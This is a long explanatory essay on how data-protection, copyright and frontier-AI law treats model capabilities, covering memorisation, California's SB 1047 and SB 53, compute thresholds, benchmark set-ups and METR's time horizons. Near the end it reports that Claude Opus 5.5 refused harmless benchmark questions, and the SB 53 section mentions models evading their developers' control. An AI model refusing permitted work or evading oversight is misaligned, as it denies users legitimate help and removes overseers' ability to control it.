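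Personal facts are often much shorter. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so one correct birthday is weak evidence that the model has memorised it. Hamburg similarly noted that plausible personal information in an answer may match the training text by coincidence.

Hamburg also argued that extraction takes too much effort for the information to count as personal data. Under EU case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The Commissioner acknowledged that one research project had spent only about $200 on queries, but objected that this figure excluded the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text. Scientists need that comparison to prove memorisation, but a stalker could check an extracted home address without it,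 by going there.

### A test based on the likelihood of extraction

In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

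This fits the technology much better than a general yes or no, but the likelihood depends on the number of tries. Suppose a model gives a person's real telephone number in one of every 10,000 answers to a certain prompt. Someone who asks ten times has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it, while a program that asks 50,000 times has a more than 99 per cent chance. The program's owner would still have to recognise the number, which is fairly easy if the real one appears five times and the invented ones all differ, but hard if the model repeats a wrong number just as often.

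Pesch (2025) cites the Board's opinion as contradicting Hamburg's view. Pesch also reports that, according to two independent sources, Hamburg expressly gave up that view at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

The disagreement matters less to Holmen than it might seem, because he was never convicted of murder and so the model had no record of a conviction for anyone to extract. A model that had memorised no personal data could still invent one. Under the Hamburg paper, he could demand that the company correct the chatbot's output, but the paper does not explain how to do this when the model generates a new answer each time someone asks.

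### Copies of songs and pictures

In November 2025 two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its answers. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

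If a model contains a copy of a song, its maker copied the song by creating the model, and anyone who downloads the weights copies it again, even if nobody ever asks for the lyrics. Lemley and Cooper note that a defence such as fair use, which permits some copying under US law, might still apply. If the model contains only information from which it can assemble the lyrics, a particular answer may infringe copyright, but the model itself probably does not.

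The two courts considered different models, different kinds of work and different national laws, so both may have been right. Lemley and Cooper warn that no single statement about memorisation is true of all models. A model may have memorised the chorus of a famous song, which appears on thousands of web pages, but be unable to reproduce a line of an obscure song by the same writer. A ruling about the famous song would then be a poor guide to the obscure one.

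US courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper think that under current law, courts will probably find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, but they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases, though he no longer works for any clients. A court that adopted this test would need to decide what "straightforward" means. A person would lose patience with a passage that takes 194 tries on average to extract, but a program could make that many quickly. The court would also need to decide how much of a song the user may type in first, because supplying the opening verse can make the rest much more probable.

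A company's filter can make a chatbot's outputs differ from those of the underlying model. Suppose the model reproduces a passage in 60 per cent of its answers to a certain prompt, and the filter catches 99 per cent of those answers. The chatbot's users will then see the passage only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a court that tests only the chatbot will underestimate what the model has memorised. If the company also releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter and get the passage 60 per cent of the time. Testing only this unfiltered model would lead a court to overestimate what the chatbot's users receive.

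### What users think happens to their data

Chatbot companies do keep ordinary records of what people type. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) examines where users think that data goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked 21 people to start booking a hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, using false personal details, and then to draw a diagram of where they thought the data went. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used one from the travel company Expedia.

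The participants' explanations fell into four types, based on the role they gave the chatbot. Some people, for example, saw it as a representative of its parent company. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of the arrangement with an outside company, and they trusted it more. This was unexpected, because people generally trust a company's own services more than third-party ones. It is also a little worrying, because the ChatGPT booking passed data between two separate companies.

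The study may have made chatbots seem more predictable than they are. In pilot sessions, people wrote their own prompts and got inconsistent responses, and some bookings failed. The researchers then supplied prompts that produced fairly consistent responses, and showed participants a screenshot of a successful booking. This was sensible in a study of data flows, but it removed the variation that might have led participants to question how they thought the system worked.

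Wang and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Zhang and others, who found that users had three ideas about how ChatGPT produces a response and two about how it improves through training. Those users were pessimistic about privacy and thought that "you can't have it both ways". Wang and colleagues' own study had 21 participants, too few to show how common their beliefs are, and it did not focus on officials. An official with similar ideas might miss Lin's distinction between a product's stored logs and the model's weights.

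### Risks the stored-record picture gets wrong

Someone who thinks of a model as a set of records may expect everybody who asks about Holmen to get the murder story. They may also assume that the model holds a file on every citizen and a full copy of every book in its training text, although it can reproduce only some of that text.

Treating outputs as stored records also hides people who are at risk but have no record to correct. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime in one of every 1,000 answers about private individuals, and users ask about ten million such individuals once each, it will make about 10,000 false accusations. Few of the people accused would find out, even if they checked their own names several times. Searching the training text for their names would not reveal the accusations either, because the model generated them in other people's conversations.

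A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore hear about very few of these cases, and an order to correct the answers about one complainant will not help the others. The regulator could instead have the company question its model about 3,000 private individuals and made-up names, in varied wording and with web search both on and off, and count the accusations. If 3,000 answers under a given setting contained none, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the rate for such questions was below about one in 1,000. It could then require a repeat of the test whenever the company replaced the model.

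## Capability written into law as a fixed property: California's frontier AI bills and compute thresholds

A law can also treat a capability as something a model either has or lacks. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have had developers determine whether their largest models had a "hazardous capability", starting before training. By August the legislature had replaced that question with one about risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which lets large companies choose which capabilities to test for and how.

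The drafters counted abilities that appear only after someone modifies a model as hazardous capabilities, so they knew more about AI than the phrase "hazardous capability" suggests. But neither their bill nor SB 53 specifies how often a model must succeed at a task before it counts as capable of it.

### What the first bill asked developers to determine

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Under the bill, a model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage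 from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had such a capability or might come close to having one. It had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. It could make the determination before training, when there was no model to test, if the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks (standard tests) than a model that plainly had no hazardous capability.

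The bill counted a capability even if it "would not manifest but for" changes that outside experts made to demonstrate it. These changes included further training, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. A company therefore could not clear a model by showing that its chatbot refused to discuss nerve gas.

The bill set no limit on how hard the experts could try, and with enough extra training almost any model could learn something dangerous. The comparison with what people could do without the model partly limited this, because a model that the experts had to teach everything would make the harm no easier to cause.

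The definition did not address how often a model had to succeed, and the bill used the same word, "capability", whether or not a low success rate was useful. A success rate of one in 10,000 can be enough for a hacker whose software checks every attempt, but it would be nearly useless to someone who had to test each version of a laboratory procedure by hand.

### One model, scores from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent

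A recent test shows how much a model's apparent ability can depend on conditions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it, and scores higher for finishing in fewer moves. ARC Prize, which makes the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day OpenAI launched the model. It gives the model's scores in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model kept only the notes it chose to write for itself. In the adapted one, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

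| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same throughout. Reasoning effort, which controls how much computing the model does before it acts, made a large difference in the standard setup and hardly any in the adapted one. More effort did not always help, since the model did better with none than with a little. The table gives one score for each setting, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance.

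The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. A tester who got 62.7 per cent could not have reached 99.9 per cent just by spending more on the same method, and would have needed to know that a better method existed.

In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the people who took the test had no such tools.

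GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a perfect score in ARC Prize's *Results*, but only with the adapted set-up (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better with the standard set-up, at 79 per cent, but ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.7 per cent for Fable, which is below Astra's perfect score. This matters for the first version of SB 1047, because a developer comparing two models could have made either one look weaker by choosing the set-up.

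Companies and journalists often report a model's score without mentioning the set-up used to get it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but does not mention the adapted set-up in that sentence. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, makes the opposite mistake by crediting only the harness, which is the software around the model. The harness cannot play the games without a model, and the weaker models on ARC Prize's list show that the model matters a great deal.

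OpenAI had already argued, about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every move. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up makes comparisons between companies fair. Both arguments are sound, and ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately. A government department choosing a supplier may want results from the common set-up or from the one the supplier sells. An official worried about misuse needs to know what the model can do in the best set-up a determined attacker could build.

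Elicitation is the search for that set-up, the one in which a model performs a task as well as it can. Testers try different instructions, add tools, allow more computing time and more attempts, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. A useful statement of capability reports these conditions along with the result. "GPT-6 Astra can solve unfamiliar games" is true but vague. An official can compare the next test with a more specific statement, such as "it scored 17.5 per cent at low effort with only its own notes".

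### Why a failed test shows less than a successful one

If a model completes a task, it can do so under those conditions at least some of the time. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. How much a failure shows depends on how good the elicitation was. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model could do the task under the best conditions, and d the probability that the test would reveal this ability if the model had it. Assuming that a model without the ability always fails:

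probability that the model has the ability, after a failed test = q × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − q × d)

Suppose q, the probability before testing that the model has the ability, is 50 per cent. If a hurried test would detect the ability, if present, only 40 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 38 per cent. If a thorough test would detect it 95 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 5 per cent. A report would describe both failures as "The model did not complete the task."

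Nobody knows d exactly, because that would require already knowing the best conditions. Testers can get a rough idea of it by having a second team test the model independently, or by checking whether their methods bring out abilities they know a model has. The value of d also falls over time, even if the model's weights stay the same, because people invent tools after the test that let them do more with the model.

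A successful test can also mislead. The model may have seen the answer during training or found it on the test computer, or a tester may have given it a hint. Investigators can look for these faults in the record of a success, but the record of a failure contains no trace of a method that nobody tried. A success by a team of specialists also does not show that an ordinary user could get the same help. An official who ignores the test conditions can therefore underestimate the risk after a failed test and overestimate it after a successful one.

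### From hazardous capability to unreasonable risk

In April 2024, the California Legislature's amended text, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept its substance. By June the bill's standard was "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, which developers can give more easily than a finding that excludes the possibility.

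The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still thought the exemption made little sense. In its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee wrote that developers had to assess a model before it existed. Developers can use smaller models to estimate how well a larger one will predict text, but they find it harder to foresee whether the larger model will be good at a particular task, such as designing a cyberattack.

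The California Chamber of Commerce went further and wrongly told the committee that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" that prevented them from training large models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had explained in April that a developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it adopted safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and tested it after training. Only an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have ruled out training. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the bill's confidence threshold for safety among several provisions that opponents misdescribed.

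The committee removed the exemption and rewrote the bill in terms of the risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". It also noticed that the old definition might not have covered a robot that stabbed people, because the robot's creator could just as easily have stabbed them.

The California Legislature passed the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) at the end of August. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and could not have released it if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and re-evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards every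 year. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance.

"Reasonably capable" still sounds like a property of the model, but whether a risk is "unreasonable" can depend on its probability. American courts often judge whether someone took reasonable care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent on average. If a safeguard cut the chance of a $500 million attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would prevent $2.5 million of damage on average, and a careful company would pay $1 million for it. If the chance started at one in a million, halving it would be worth $250. The final text made such chances relevant, although nobody can estimate them precisely for a new model.

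### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and the amount of computing used to develop them, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company deployed its system in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

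The point about small models was a good one, because the bill would have excluded any model that cost $100 million or less to train, however dangerous it was. A state agency could have updated the computing threshold from 2027, but it could not have changed the cost rule.

Newsom's point about settings is right for some risks and wrong for others. A model that ranks job applicants does more harm in a personnel office than in a classroom exercise, so a regulator should ask where it is running. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, the person who misuses it chooses the setting, and the company may have sold it for a harmless use such as writing recipes. Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but his message did not discuss the tests that the bill required, which would have produced some of that evidence.

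### What SB 53 requires instead

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk".

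A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

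| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the developer exclude a hazardous capability? | Is there an unreasonable risk of critical harm? | Has the model reached a threshold the company has defined? |
| Later modifications | Count, even if outside experts make them | Tests must assess their risks | A substantially modified model needs a new report |
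| Repeat assessment | Yearly review of the safety protocol | Yearly re-evaluation of capabilities and safeguards | Yearly review of the framework |
| Required success rate or number of attempts | None | None | None |

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. The summaries need not describe the tools, instructions or number of attempts behind those results. Suppose one company reports that its model produced no working attacks in 50 attempts without tools, and another reports two in 1,000 attempts with the best tools available. The second model looks more dangerous, possibly only because its company tested it harder. Readers who saw only the results would tend to penalise the company that did more testing.

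The law has a similar gap when a model's capabilities change after release. The developer decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report, although its framework must explain how it decides. Another company could release a tool that makes an old model much better at hacking without the developer modifying anything. The yearly review of the framework might lead the developer to test the model again, but the law does not clearly require this.

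The advantage of letting companies define the thresholds is that they can revise them as testing methods improve, while a figure in a statute would soon be out of date. A company must publish a justification for any material change, so outsiders can at least see when it raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it.

### Counting operations

Both bills, like several other laws, use the amount of computing in training to decide which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model as follows:

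training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to change the weights. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above both.

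A company can calculate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. A capability test can't be run until a model exists, and its result depends on how the test is set up. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The law reflects the advantages of compute by requiring the department to prefer rules that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

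Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds on similar grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They regard training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and seven are dangerous. If 20 models exceed the threshold, including five of the dangerous ones, a regulator can find those five by examining 2 per cent of the models. The other two are among the 980 models below the threshold, so the regulator would need another way to find them and should not treat models below the threshold as safe.

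In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relation between computing and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work well. One reason is that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the European threshold too.

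Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, to give it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) adds that newer models do much of their computing when they answer a question. SB 53 does not count this computing towards its threshold, though it does count fine-tuning and other later training, which SB 1047 did not do in the same way. The omission matters because a model can perform better with more computing at the answering stage, without further training. Every row of the table uses the same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, and its score in the standard set-up rose from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent between low and maximum effort.

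Further training by other people was a particular problem for SB 1047. The original developer remained responsible for modified copies of a model unless someone else used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could give a guarantee covering so much further training. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The company's own guidance suggested that roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. A modification may therefore need very little computing compared with the original training, though a change in behaviour need not be dangerous.

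The Center for Data Innovation also objects that the thresholds will soon cover too many models. No model had crossed 10²⁶ operations when President Biden's 2023 executive order adopted that figure, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The growing count is weak support for the objection, because a dangerous ability does not become safer when 200 models have it. The threshold would be too low only if most of those models turned out to be harmless. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had thought that possible, but it also thought that models trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be dangerous.

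### New York, Illinois and the federal proposals

Other American legislation has largely copied California's threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and set a minimum training cost of $100 million. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The amendments thereby removed the provision on distilled models, which dealt most directly with small models that inherit the abilities of large ones. The center also reports that Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, use California's definition.

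The laws have differed more on likelihood. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the RAISE Act, while still a bill, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. California requires only a foreseeable and material risk. The difference is large for rare disasters. A 2 per cent chance that a model will help kill 50 people is surely material, but few people would call the deaths probable.

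Europe's law is the most flexible about capability. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also change the threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change. Comparisons between models depend on the test set-up, as the reversal between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shows. The Commission would therefore need to check how the developer ran its tests.

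Proposals in Congress in 2026 have gone beyond disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a bill for models with "the most advanced capabilities". The bill would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

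Three other proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. An agency enforcing such a limit would first have to choose a test set-up, because the measured growth can depend on it. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 7.6 percentage points in the standard set-up and by 0.1 in the adapted one.

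## A success rate read as an ability: METR's time horizon

Neither of California's frontier AI bills sets a success rate, but the best-known measure from the evaluator METR includes one. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 METR put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours. People who repeat such figures often leave out the success rate, and so claim that AI can do 27 hours of skilled work.

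### From timed engineers to a fitted curve

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. The average is a geometric mean, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR lacked valid timings for 29 per cent of tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

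The AI system then attempts each task, normally six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to them:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. a reflects how good the system is overall, and b sets how much its odds fall each time the task length doubles. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50 per cent.

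METR also publishes much shorter horizons for 80 per cent success. A forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points determine the curve and give a b of about 0.56, so doubling the length of a task divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. The other rows of this table follow from the same curve.

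| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The 99 per cent figure in the last row is little more than a guess. METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which a system has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Starting from GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, that curve gives 44 minutes at 80 per cent and about 2 minutes at 99 per cent, four times the figure in the table.

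*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Its figure of 27 hours comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the ratio between the 80 and 50 per cent horizons were the same for the newest models as for GPT-5, their 80 per cent horizon would be about five hours.

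### What "half the time" means

METR says that the 50 per cent success rate in its time horizon lies between an even chance on every task and certain success on half of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Trying again therefore helps less than the headline figure suggests. If a model had an even chance on every task, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time, and all five would succeed 3 per cent of the time. If it instead always succeeded on a third of tasks, never succeeded on another third and had an even chance on the rest, those figures would be 66 and 34 per cent. Six successes in six attempts also don't establish that a model succeeds at a task every time, because a model with an 80 per cent chance would pass all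 six about a quarter of the time.

The number of hours is also easy to misunderstand. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time.

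### How the condition gets lost

In *AI models are outperforming expectations*, CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates what AI can do, describes METR as tracking the maximum length of task that models can "reliably complete". But a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, which is not reliable, and it can sometimes complete longer ones. GPT-5's curve gives it a one-in-five chance on tasks more than five times as long. A reader who believed CivAI's description would overestimate the model as a worker and underestimate its usefulness to someone who can tolerate failures.

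Faisal's headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), presents the November result in the same way, and the article's opening paragraphs do not mention the 50 per cent success rate. Twenty-seven hours is also less than three and a half eight-hour days, which is short of a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats *MIT Technology Review*'s remark that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complex.

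Few laws or bills appear to cite the time horizon, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 uses it. Its influence on officials seems mostly indirect. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from US Senator Bernie Sanders. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, engineers and businesspeople have shared screenshots of the chart endlessly, and a Google DeepMind engineer called the measure "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". A screenshot shows a steep line, but viewers have to read the label on the vertical axis to learn that each point represents an even chance of success.

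People who cite a time horizon also tend to leave out the kind of work it was measured on. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it sets for employees.

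Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates by converting scores from a different index, which may account for part of the gap. But a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion alone. An official planning to use AI in a government office should expect results closer to the companies' internal ones.

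### Predicting where a model will fail

Someone who remembers the success rate still has to guess which tasks will fail. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn to do this. Participants inspected objects from an imaginary assembly line, accepted or ignored an AI's recommendation about each one, and then found out whether the AI had been right. The researchers varied the pattern of the AI's errors. People did worse when describing the pattern took more features of an object, and when the errors were partly random, so that the AI failed on only some of the objects that fitted the pattern.

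Randomness makes an AI's weaknesses harder to notice. If an AI always fails on small blue objects, a person needs to see only one to discover the weakness. If it fails on half of them at random, a person who has seen two has a one-in-four chance of having seen no failure, and may conclude that the AI can be trusted with small blue objects.

Language models are harder to learn about, because nobody can list the features of every possible question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks from two standard tests, of people who saw what a model got right or wrong and then judged where else it might succeed. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgments, but the models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences,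 more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. This happens because a strong model's good answers encourage people to give it questions it will get wrong, whereas they are warned off a weak model by its mistakes.

In a 2024 paper, *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux argued that one reason for such misjudgments is that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. In their laboratory experiments, participants concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy and from its successes on tasks that people find hard. They also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those that did not resemble what a person might have expected to hear reduced users' trust and engagement more.

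Such people have even less basis for judging recent models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same kinds of questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People did best on questions about images (84 per cent) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 per cent). Models did best on mathematics and procedures (98 per cent) and worst on images (83 per cent). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered different sets of questions and the researchers had picked questions that models tended to fail. Still, a legislator who watched a model solve a hard logic problem would have no grounds for trusting it to count mugs in a picture.

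Answers to similar questions are a poor guide too. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four that tested the same skill but varied details such as names or layout. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in its group. Among the 12 best models, between 61 and 85 per cent of the groups with any failure had just one troublesome question. Models from different companies often had trouble with the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, so checking one chatbot against another would have helped little.

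These findings raise a doubt about the time horizon itself, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This works fairly well overall on software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems they studied than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

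### The same easy questions, sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues designed their test mainly to measure consistency. It has 136 groups of four questions. A group could enter the final set only if at least three of four people had answered its original question correctly and at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Eighteen models then answered each question six times.

The researchers used the six answers to calculate how a model would do in four tries. Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times out of six. Its score for a single try is 83 per cent. Any four of the six answers must include a correct one, so its score for at least one success is 100 per cent. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one, so its score for four successes is 33 per cent. The strictest score for a group multiplies the four-success scores of its four questions,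 so all 16 answers have to be right.

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the usual measure and 29.4 points behind on the strict one. About four points of Opus's shortfall came from refusals, which counted as failures although the questions were harmless.

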